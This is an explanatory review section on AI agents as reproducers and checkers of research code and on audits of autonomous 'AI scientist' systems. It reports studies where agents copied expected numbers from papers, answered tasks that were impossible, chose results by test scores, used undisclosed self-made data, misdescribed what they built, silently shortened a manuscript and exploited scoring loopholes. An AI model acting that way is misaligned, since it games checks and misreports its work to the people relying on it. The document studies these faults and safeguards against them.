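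**Organising thousands of analyses.** The programs in a large agent-written set are difficult to compare, and a list of choices drawn up in advance will miss some that the agents made. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 decisions recovered from Bertran and colleagues' runs did not fit the categories used to classify them. The paper's method builds its categories from the programs instead. A language model extracts each decision from the code, groups equivalent decisions from different programs, and links every group to the lines it came from, while a person settles the doubtful cases.

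ForkSCOPE also marks decisions that appear in the code but not in the accompanying report. This would be useful even for a single package, because a reader who can't follow the code could still ask why the program drops people over 50 when the report never mentions it. ForkSCOPE hides how each choice affects the result while the reviewer judges whether the categories are right, so she can't favour the choices that lead to a preferred answer.

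### Why agreement between agents can mislead

Agents that learned from similar text may share the same habits. If twenty of them all report about 4.2%, they may agree because of those habits, and the official could be wrong to conclude that the estimate is reliable. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have shared blind spots.

Gao and Xiao's experiment provides the clearest evidence. All 150 agents estimated trends by the same basic method, a regression on time, whereas 58% of teams in the human experiment calculated relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged the regression, so training may not be the whole explanation. The agents' choice of method also varied with the model they were based on. To measure market efficiency, 87% of agents based on Claude Sonnet used one statistic and every agent based on Claude Opus used another.

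Gao and Xiao also ran 35 agents with OpenAI's Codex. The middle half of the Codex estimates for volume spanned only 1.7 percentage points, compared with 10.7 for the Claude agents. This narrow range could make the answer seem more certain than it was, because 34 of the 35 agents had chosen to count shares. The one that counted dollars found a rise of 5.8%, similar to the results of the Claude agents that did so.

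Discussion between agents can make the problem worse. When Gao and Xiao's agents revised their work after written reviews by other agents, the spread of estimates hardly changed. After they read the five top-rated reports, the spread shrank by 80–99% among agents that adopted the same kind of measure. There was little sign that they had found better reasons for their choice of measure. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars.

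Agents' estimates can agree closely and still be far from the truth. Suppose each agent's estimate is typically wrong by 2 percentage points (the standard deviation of its error), and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.9. The estimates differ only by the part of the error the agents don't share, which has a standard deviation of 2 × √(1 − 0.9), or about 0.6 points. Averaging a thousand estimates removes almost all of that part but leaves the shared error, which has a standard deviation of 2 × √0.9, or about 1.9 points. The official would see estimates tightly grouped around 4.2% when the true effect could easily be 2%. Nobody knows the real correlation, and nobody can work it out from the agents' answers alone.

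The spread can also be too wide, as when some agents count shares and others count dollars, or when an experimenter assigns the agents extreme beliefs. The spread is therefore more useful as a list of choices to examine than as a margin of error.

Using models from several companies should help, since they tend to analyse data somewhat differently, but it may not help enough. Alizadeh and colleagues compared Claude Code and Codex with human teams on seven measures of support for social policy. On the measure that combined the others, both agents' results differed from the human teams' in the same direction, which suggests that the agents built that measure in the same way. The official could also ask a statistician to propose a method before seeing what the agents did.

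Adding analysts, whether human or AI, can't supply information that is missing from the data. For example, if no column records motivation, differences in motivation could bias every agent's estimate in the same way. To detect this bias, the official would need other evidence, such as the earnings of equally motivated applicants whom the scheme turned away because it was full.

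## Tests of AI agents as checkers of computation packages

The official may only want to know whether the package she already has works, rather than see more analyses of the job-training data. An AI agent can install the software, run the code and compare the numbers for her, but then she has to rely on the agent's account of what happened. Researchers have tested agents as checkers with the whole package, with the data and a description of the methods, and with only the published paper.

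### Agents with the code and data

Early results were poor. In *REPRO-Bench* (2025), agents received 112 social science papers with their packages and had to judge whether the main findings reproduced. The best agent was right 36.6% of the time. *PaperRepro* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) improved on the best earlier score by about a fifth by using separate agents to run the packages and judge the results.

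General-purpose coding agents have since done much better on a narrower task. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from 54 papers. This study is separate from Alizadeh's experiment with steered agents. A typical task asked for one coefficient or one feature of a graph. The team removed titles and authors' names from the packages and blocked web searches. They included only results that were identical each time people ran the code, plus ten tasks that were impossible because data or code were missing.

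Claude Code answered 93.4% of the tasks correctly and Codex 62.1%. Codex often couldn't get the code to run, for example because a file path existed only on the author's computer. Claude Code always produced an answer, so its errors came without the warning a crash would have given. It answered every task correctly for 78% of the papers. A journal that relied on its answers and rejected papers over any mismatch would have wrongly rejected about a fifth of the papers.

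The benchmark contains no packages that run properly but give a different number from the one in the paper. It therefore doesn't show how often these agents would notice such a mismatch, which is a large part of a checker's job.

The team repeated the test with the published paper included. In a third version, the agents also had to explore alternative analyses and choose results close to the published ones.

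| What the agent had | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, impossible tasks | Codex, impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and data | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Code, data and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90% |
| The same, with a request to match the paper | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70% | 60% |

Access to the paper helped the agents slightly overall but made them worse at recognising impossible tasks. Claude Code gave an answer in 11 of 30 attempts at these tasks instead of reporting that the material was missing. Alizadeh and colleagues found that agents tended to take the expected number from the paper.

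They attribute the low scores in the last row to the request. But Claude Code did no better on the impossible tasks when it had the paper without the request, so the paper itself seems to have caused its errors. Only Codex appears to have done even worse when the request was added. With only ten impossible tasks, the size of either effect is uncertain.

An older test, CORE-Bench, has become too easy in its original form, at least for social science. It uses packages from CodeOcean, a platform where authors store their code in a ready-to-run container. Alizadeh and colleagues report that, across several fields, the best agent scored 19% on the hardest level in 2024 and an agent in a later evaluation scored 51.1%. On the 28 social science papers alone, Claude Code and Codex both scored 100%.

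When the team removed the papers' titles and authors, the scores fell to 88.9% and 76.5%. Before that, the agents may have recognised some papers and known their results. Removing the names may also have made the packages harder to run, since Codex had completed every task before but failed to complete 16.7% of them afterwards.

### Repairs that change the analysis

Many packages need repairs before they will run. *Automating Computational Reproducibility in Social Science* (Shah, Hopfgartner and Bleier, 2026) tests how well AI can make these repairs, using 130 broken versions created from five working studies. The least damaged versions had faults such as a wrong file path. Others lacked variables or short pieces of code, and the worst lacked whole functions.

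The team compared two ways of using the language model Qwen3-Coder. With prompting, the model received the broken script and the error message and returned a new script, up to five times. As an agent, it could open files, edit them and rerun the analysis for up to 20 minutes. A repair counted as a success only if its output matched the original study's.

| Damage | Prompting, with full information | Agent in OpenCode | Agent in Claude Code |
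|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 52.9% | 81.5% | 96.3% |
| Moderate | 55.3% | 76.9% | 91.7% |
| Missing parts of the analysis | 54.2% | 69.2% | 82.1% |

The gap between OpenCode and Claude Code, which ran the same model, shows that a checker's reliability also depends on the software around the model. The agents could have looked at the correct outputs, which were in the same container as the broken code, but Shah and colleagues inspected the logs and found that none had done so before finishing.

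They knew what each study should produce, but a checker of a new package has only the number she is trying to verify. Suppose the program in the job-training package stops because the function that removes duplicate payroll records is missing. The agent writes a replacement that keeps each person's first record, although the original kept the latest. If the program then prints 3.6, the official can't tell whether the report or the repair is wrong. If the agent tries several replacements until the program prints 4.2, the match is very weak evidence that the report is right.

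One safeguard is to limit what the agent can change. Xu and Yang's workflow, for example, lets the model choose only among prepared repairs. *FactReview*, an AI system for reviewing research papers, has more detailed rules:

- The agent may change software versions, file paths and the settings that launch the program, but not the model, the data or the evaluation.
- Each repair must address a failure that actually occurred. A result that differs from the published one is not a reason to change the experiment.
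- The agent has at most three rounds of repair and must record every change to the files.

A finished run must also use the same model and the same part of the same dataset as the claim, and calculate the same metric in the same way. If a paper claims 90% accuracy on 10,000 test cases and the supplied command uses only 500 of them, a result of 90% doesn't confirm the claim.

Of the 28 papers with code in *FactReview*'s evaluation, 14 had at least one experiment that ran to completion, but only eight provided valid evidence about a claim. Repairs raised the number of valid tasks from 24 to 36 out of 56. One paper described a program that creates 3D city scenes from written instructions. The agent ran it with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district". Both runs produced images, which would have satisfied someone checking only whether the code ran, but the program had sent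 the same description to its drawing component each time, so the instructions had made no difference.

The evaluation covered 300 papers, most of which had no code to run. Of the claims that human annotators considered flawed or questionable, *FactReview* wrongly labelled 6.8% as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex with the same instructions. The comparison may favour *FactReview*, because the annotators started from a list of claims that its software had extracted.

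Running code reduced the system's error rate only slightly, from 8.0% to 6.5% in the 28 papers with code. In the full system, a language model assesses the evidence, and an ordinary program applies fixed rules to those assessments to reach a verdict. When the language model applied the rules itself, the error rate rose by more, from 6.8% to 12.4%. The official could likewise let an agent run the package but use a simple program to decide whether the result is within the tolerance.

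### Rewriting the analysis without the code

An agent can also ignore the producer's code and write its own from the description of the methods. Like a rewrite by a second programmer, this tests whether the producer's code matches the description.

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 48 economics and political science papers that the Institute for Replication had found fully reproducible. A language model extracted the methods from each paper and made copies of the results tables with the numbers removed. Other agents then had to fill in the tables from the extracted methods and the least processed data in the package, without seeing the paper, its results or its code.

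The agents got the sign of a coefficient right 75% to 91% of the time, depending on the model and the software around it. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right 68% of the time. For the best agent, more than 80% of coefficients were within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. That tolerance is generous, because if the standard error of the job-training estimate were one percentage point, any result from about 2.2% to 6.2% would pass. These figures also exclude coefficients that the agents failed to produce, about 14% of coefficients for the best agent.

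The same agent often gave different answers when it repeated the task. In 25% to 32% of comparisons between runs, the answers differed by more than 1.96 standard errors. A single failed rewrite is therefore weak evidence against a paper.

Some failures came from gaps in the papers. One paper didn't mention that its dataset coded Democrats as 200, so one agent guessed 100 and another guessed 200. Kohler and colleagues attribute the largest share of the discrepancies to unclear or inaccurate descriptions. A language model made these attributions, though, and human auditors confirmed only 33 of the 49 they examined.

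A rerun and a rewrite answer different questions, so their results are most useful together.

| Rerun of the original code | Rewrite from the description | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Matches | Matches | The code follows the description, or both programs share an error |
| Matches | Differs | The original code has a bug, the description is incomplete, or the new program is wrong |
| Differs | Matches | The package is damaged, or it holds the wrong version of the code |
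| Differs | Differs | The reported number may be wrong, or each check may have failed for its own reason |

If the job-training report says people over 60 were excluded but the code excludes people over 50, a rewrite that follows the report includes the people in their fifties. It might give 3.1, and that result would help the official find the mistake. A rewrite wouldn't expose wrong payroll records or an unsuitable comparison group, because it uses the same data and method.

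A matching result from rewritten code is stronger evidence if the agent has never seen the original code. Kohler and colleagues compared ten papers published before and after the models' training data ended and found no significant difference in performance. This is somewhat reassuring, but ten papers are too few to rule out memorisation.

### Working from the paper alone

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, gave agents even less material. The agents had each paper's text and figures and any data it included or cited, but could not use the authors' code. In 12 runs on four papers, they matched all 158 results they set out to reproduce.

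This perfect score is less impressive than it seems because the agents could see the published answers and chose which results to reproduce and what would count as a match. In repeated runs on the same paper, they divided it into different targets and used different rules for accepting evidence. Alizadeh and colleagues report that in PaperBench, an earlier test with grading criteria informed by the papers' authors, the best agent scored 27% and human experts scored 41%. The two tests used different models and papers, so the gap between the agents' scores can't be attributed to the grading alone.

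The workflow protects against some false claims of success. For each result, the agent must record the run that produced it, the code and settings, and a comparison with the paper. An external program checks these records and compares hashes to find figures copied from the paper. Hans and Bilionis acknowledge that comparing hashes would miss a figure the agent had altered slightly, though they saw no such copying.

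A paper's text may not contain enough information to choose between reasonable analyses. *Reconstructing Implicit Scientific Knowledge* (Wang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in agents' attempts to reproduce a 2022 study of old stars near the centre of the Milky Way. The study gave the spread of these stars as about 2.7 kiloparsecs, or roughly 8,800 light years. Every attempt confirmed that the stars were concentrated near the centre, but none initially reproduced that figure.

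The team then identified three choices that the description left open: which stars to include (three options), whether to leave out the sky near the galaxy's plane, and whether to correct a small bias in the measurements. Combining these options gave 12 analyses (3 × 2 × 2). All 12 ran successfully, but their results ranged from 2.16 to 3.53 kiloparsecs, and only one came close to 2.70.

The correction concerns parallax, the apparent shift in a star's position as the Earth orbits the Sun. A star's distance in kiloparsecs is 1 divided by its parallax in milliarcseconds, a very small unit of angle. The Gaia spacecraft measures parallaxes that are slightly too small, so astronomers add about 0.02 milliarcseconds. A star 8 kiloparsecs away has a parallax of 0.125, but Gaia would measure 0.105, which would put the star at 9.5 kiloparsecs. The agents had read about the correction in the paper,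 but they didn't recognise that it affected this calculation until they saw the 12 results.

One match among 12 results is weak evidence that the agents had recovered the original method. If 12 results were spread evenly over that range, neighbouring results would be about 0.12 kiloparsecs apart, so one would always fall within about 0.06 kiloparsecs of the published value. The correction has separate support because the paper mentions it. The choice of stars is less certain, because the selection rule in the paper gave nearly 30,000 stars, while the published analysis used 18,000 to 20,000.

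Wang and colleagues also examined 13 astronomy papers in *Nature* and judged that 11 left at least one necessary choice unclear. They caution that some of these problems may come from faulty text extraction or missing supplementary files. Their paper has placeholders where the names and settings of the AI models should be.

### Keeping the expected answer from the agent

An agent that knows the published number may copy it, or keep adjusting its analysis until it gets that number. In early versions of Kohler and colleagues' experiment, agents that could see the results often copied them. For the final version, the researchers therefore hid the numbers, scanned the logs for access to forbidden files, and checked the programs for results typed in by hand.

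Telling an agent not to aim for the published result may help, but there is little evidence on how well this works. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026), agents tried to reproduce measurements of X-rays from Cygnus X-1, a black hole and its companion star. They knew the published values but were told not to tune the analysis towards them and to report any discrepancy above three standard errors. All ten measurements of how strongly the X-rays were polarised were lower than the published values, by 0.2 to 2.4 standard errors. If the agents had tuned the analysis, they would probably have come closer. The reporting rule can miss a consistent difference between analyses when each discrepancy is small. Here, none was large enough to report, but all ten were in the same direction, which suggests such a difference even though the measurements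 overlap and aren't independent.

A stricter approach is to stop agents from seeing results that could influence their choices. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) describes a workflow for 324 papers in which agents first reproduce the main estimate and then test alternative analyses. The agents that rebuild the data are not allowed to estimate the effect under study. Another agent finalizes the list of alternative analyses before any agent runs them, and no agent checks its own work.

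The official could hide the answer in a similar way by withholding the report and removing the expected outputs and any old result files from the package before giving it to the agent. The agent might then struggle with poorly documented code. Giving Codex access to the paper reduced the share of papers on which it failed to produce an answer from 27% to 5.6%. A copy of the methods section with the results blacked out might provide the same help without giving away the answer.

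She can also test the agent before relying on it. She could change the 4.2 in a copy of the report to 4.7 and ask the agent to check it against the unaltered package. In a copy of the package, she could delete the payroll file. If the agent confirms the 4.7, or still reports an estimate when the payroll data is missing, she shouldn't trust it to check the real package.

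## Audits of AI systems that document their own research

Some AI systems choose a question, run the experiments and write the paper with little or no human help. Usually nobody watches the work as it happens, so anyone checking it later depends on the records the system leaves. Several teams have compared papers by such systems with the underlying code, data and logs.

### Four faults in two AI scientist systems

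Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that it could not have been in the underlying language models' training data. A program has to learn a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting a row of coloured shapes, for example that the row must contain exactly three triangles. They then built a separate test for each of four faults.

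**Choosing easy tests.** Each system had to pick four of 20 datasets to test its method on. The datasets ranged from easy to very hard, but had meaningless names and were listed in random order. The only clue to a dataset's difficulty was its "best previous score", which Luo and colleagues had made up. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. This does no harm when the order is random, but a user who happened to list easy datasets first would get an easy test. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five tiers, compared with 18% when it couldn't see the scores.

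**Leakage.** Luo and colleagues secretly reversed 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data. A program that had learned the rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers. They found no such cheating in 20 runs of each system. However, Agent Laboratory evaluated its method on only part of the data in one run and generated its own dataset in another, and neither paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or self-generated data in five runs, and its papers did not always say so. Four of those five runs reported an accuracy of 97% or more, presumably because the generated data had no reversed answers.

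A package from one of these runs could reproduce its 100% result every time. A checker could detect the switch by comparing the test file's hash with the hash of the file the system received.

**Choosing a flattering measure.** The systems could report two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many colours. Luo and colleagues planted errors that lowered one measure more than the other. They found no sign that either system deliberately picked the higher one, but the choices were arbitrary. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, even when the errors lowered that measure more. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others, including some it invented.

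**Choosing results by their test scores.** Researchers normally compare versions of a program on validation data and use the test data only once, at the end. Both systems have a component that judges finished experiments and selects the best. Luo and colleagues gave this component sets of five experiments whose validation and test scores ranked them the same way. They then reversed the order of the test scores and changed nothing else.

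| Experiment selected | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

In the reversed sets, the AI Scientist v2 picked the experiment with the worst validation score almost half the time, because that experiment had the best test score. If the component had ignored the test scores, its choices would have stayed about the same. Roth found that this kind of selection inflates results much more than most textbook examples of leakage do. However, the reversed sets are artificial, since an experiment that does best in validation rarely does worst in testing. They show that test scores influence the choice, but not how much this inflates a typical result.

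### Auditing the paper alone or with its logs

Luo and colleagues next tested whether an AI auditor could detect the four faults. For each fault they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the fault. They planted faults by hand where the systems had rarely or never committed them. The auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received either the paper alone or the paper with the system's logs and code.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
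|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts, all faults | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Faulty projects flagged | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Sound projects flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |
| Correct verdicts, leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Correct verdicts, choosing by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. An auditor with only the paper flagged sound projects almost as often as faulty ones, so its flags meant very little. The logs and code made the flags informative, but a 30% false-alarm rate is far too high for a journal to reject papers based on them. The auditor received the logs and code together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Luo and colleagues also altered the logs to match the leakage they planted in the code. A real system that kept poor logs would be harder to audit.

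### Code that nothing ties to the reported result

In *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined individual claims from four systems, including the AI Scientist v2 and their own system, Xcientist. A language model checked whether the cited literature supported the idea, whether the system ran the design described in the report, and whether the experiments supported the conclusion. It labelled each claim "supported", "drifted" if the evidence contradicted it, or "unverifiable" if the records were too incomplete to tell.

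The table adds up the results from three research tasks. Some claims needed more than one kind of check and count more than once.

| System | Checks | Supported | Drifted | Unverifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoScientist | 111 | 54 | 1 | 56 |
| InternAgent-1.5 | 111 | 40 | 6 | 65 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 122 | 64 | 7 | 51 |
| Xcientist | 362 | 333 | 3 | 26 |

For the other three systems, the auditor confirmed few mismatches but could not settle half of the checks. The records were weakest on whether the described design was the one that ran. The auditor could not settle 86 of 114 such checks, compared with 7 of 122 for Xcientist.

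Wang and colleagues then had GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web, search more widely for the missing evidence. Of the 172 unverifiable checks for the other systems, 113 were supported, 34 had drifted and 25 remained unresolved. A missing record is therefore poor evidence that a claim is false, but still a reason for caution. At least 20% of the claims that the first audit couldn't settle had drifted, compared with 8% of those it could. The change of auditor may explain part of this gap.

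Xcientist's lead is unsurprising, because Wang and colleagues designed it to keep these records and also ran the audit. The four systems also made different claims, some of which may have been easier to check. Human reviewers examined 20 of the labels and agreed with 14. They changed the other six, five of them because they found records that the automated audit had lacked.

Several of the 20 cases concern execution identity, Keita and Homan's term for evidence that a result came from particular code and data. The package from an EvoScientist study contained copies of the source code with matching hashes, but no record of which code and software versions each run had used. The hashes showed that the copies were identical but did not show that any of them had produced the results.

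An AI Scientist v2 study had a similar gap. Reviewers could confirm the reported error figures and check that a formula in the code had the claimed mathematical property. But the earlier and later results pointed to different program files, and no command or hash connected the completed runs to the version described.

In an InternAgent study, reviewers recovered a manifest for each of two runs and matched its hashes to the source files. This let them confirm that one method had an error of about 0.002 and the alternative had an error of about 0.101.

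These links matter because systems sometimes build something other than what they describe. The AI Scientist v2 once proposed an addition to an existing model but built a replacement for it, so its results did not test the addition. In another study, it reported that a training technique slightly helped on one problem and hurt on two others, but the settings recorded for each run showed the opposite.

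A matching rerun provides most of the missing evidence that the packaged code produced the job-training estimate, but this is harder to show for the three-week training run behind the estimate's job categories. If the agent edited the training program after the run finished, the package might contain only the edited version, and the official wouldn't have the resources for the rerun that might expose the difference. The software that launches the run should therefore record hashes of the code and data at launch, along with the software versions, settings and seed, and add a hash of the output when the run ends.

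### What these systems release

Few systems publish enough for such an audit. Ding and colleagues surveyed 24 systems and found that 83% released code and 38% released seeds, execution records, or both. The share that released both may be lower. The survey relied on public materials and did not test whether any of the code runs.

Sixteen of the 24 systems (67%) disclosed how they selected the results they reported. This figure is less certain than the others. A second person independently coded ten of the systems, working only from abstracts, and agreed with the first coder 90% of the time on released materials but only 60% of the time on selection.

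Disclosure also doesn't prevent the fault. Ding and colleagues list the AI Scientist v2 among the systems that released execution records and disclosed how they select results. Luo and colleagues found, with the help of this openness, that the system still favoured high test scores.

### Work that ran but did not hold up

Good records can't make up for poor research. In a July 2026 study, Peter Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished AI papers to write down their main research questions, and gave each question to an agent. The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 for model use, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. They completed all the engineering without human help and ran hundreds of experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions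 and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes more than a hundred hours spent reading AI agents' logs to find out what had gone wrong in their research. One reviewer had written that the results seemed "clearly a result of post hoc choices". The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but soon dropped them on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data. When automated reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats instead of changing the research. The finished papers and code would have given little sign of the abandoned directions.

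Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at such work. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Another run with a different model showed the same weaknesses.

A much larger experiment, on the research platform alphaXiv, suggests that reviewers miss flaws when they don't run the code. Over 12 weeks in late 2026, 936 agents produced 936 studies, each with code and data. Times Higher Education reports that the papers scored higher than recent human preprints on rigour and reproducibility detail, but lower on novelty. When evaluation relied on the text alone, however, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in the experimental code. In the final week, one of the laboratories started a journal whose AI reviewers ran the code on the data and caught flaws that text-only AI review had missed.

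Soha's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news article, reports that when important criticisms were tested by running code and checking data, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. The article doesn't make clear whether this means the paper's conclusion or the reviewer's. Either way, the result is evidence against relying on review by text alone, since testing changed a conclusion in about half of these cases. If the papers' conclusions were the ones reversed, the rate among all 936 papers is probably lower, because the 156 cases presumably involved papers that had already drawn serious criticism. The study has not yet been peer reviewed.

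### Linking each number to its code

Some systems are designed to make their claims easier to trace. An early example, data-to-paper (2024), linked the numbers in its manuscripts to the code that produced them.

Kosmos, a 2025 system, keeps a separate record for each line of investigation. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), which compares three research agents, describes 50 such records. They contain notebooks with code and its output, transcripts of the system's memory, and files the system generated. An ordinary coding agent in the same comparison left a single working folder that mixed logs, code, data and figures. An auditor would have to search that folder to find the source of a claim.

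*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) studies decision-making programs. AI agents wrote the analysis code and helped draft the results. A script generates every reported number from the logged files, and an automatic check compares the numbers in the paper with those files. The researchers also tested each analysis script on cases with known answers before using it on any results. These safeguards caught two errors: one statistic had included decisions that a game player made without ammunition, and an agent had silently shortened the manuscript.

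The audit by Wang and colleagues gives some idea of how accurate closely tracked claims can be. Of 137 checks on whether Xcientist's experiments supported its conclusions, 129 passed, one found a mismatch and seven remained unresolved. The mismatch was in a report that gave a range of improvements as 1.06–1.75% instead of the 1.05–1.76% in the stored results. A script that copied the numbers into the report would have prevented it.

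In another mistake they describe, an Xcientist report claimed that a technique made training more stable, but the experiments had measured only the final error. No script would have prevented this, because the claim would have been unsupported even if every number had been correct and linked to its code.

### A log of every run

Together, these audits identify several records that a package built around the final result often lacks:

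- every run, including those that crashed or that the system abandoned
- the code, data and settings of each run, with hashes taken at launch
- any subset or self-generated data that replaced the data supplied
- the scores by which the system chose between results, and the results it rejected
- the instructions the agent received, and any later changes to them

The list of runs is the most important, because without it a checker may not know there is anything else to ask for. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) shows that such reporting is practical. It reports every run of a system that chooses its own research questions, including 13 runs during development. Changing one or two sentences of the instructions coincided with large shifts in the topics the system chose. Nobody could have learned this from a single finished paper. A reviewer based on a different company's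 model also reruns each study from its records before the agent revises the paper.

Suppose the job-training package came with this log:

| Run | Hash of the code | Data | Estimate | In the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a41f | All 1,140 people | 2.9% | No |
| 2 | c07e | All 1,140 people | Crashed | No |
| 3 | c07e | Sample of 400 | 4.6% | No |
| 4 | d318 | All 1,140 people | 3.1% | No |
| 5 | 9b2d | All 1,140 people | 4.2% | Yes |

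The official can see without reading any code that 4.2% was the highest of the three estimates for the full group, and that the program changed just before that estimate appeared. She can also check that the program in her package has the hash 9b2d. The change may have been a legitimate correction, such as removing duplicate payroll records, and a statistician can check whether it was by comparing the last two versions of the program.

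The software that launches the runs should write this log, since an agent may leave out a run it considers unimportant. The agent's notes are still worth keeping. *Infinity Machine* (2026), a report on a self-improving research agent, describes four incidents in which agents exploited a loophole to raise their scores. In two of them, the agents had described the loophole in their own reports before the operator noticed it in the scores. In the other two, the notes contained no such warning.

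Like the logging service that Keita and Homan propose, this log would miss runs made elsewhere. It can also be too long to read. Kirgis and colleagues needed more than a hundred hours to study the logs from their experiment, so an official who must decide within days will read the five-line table instead.
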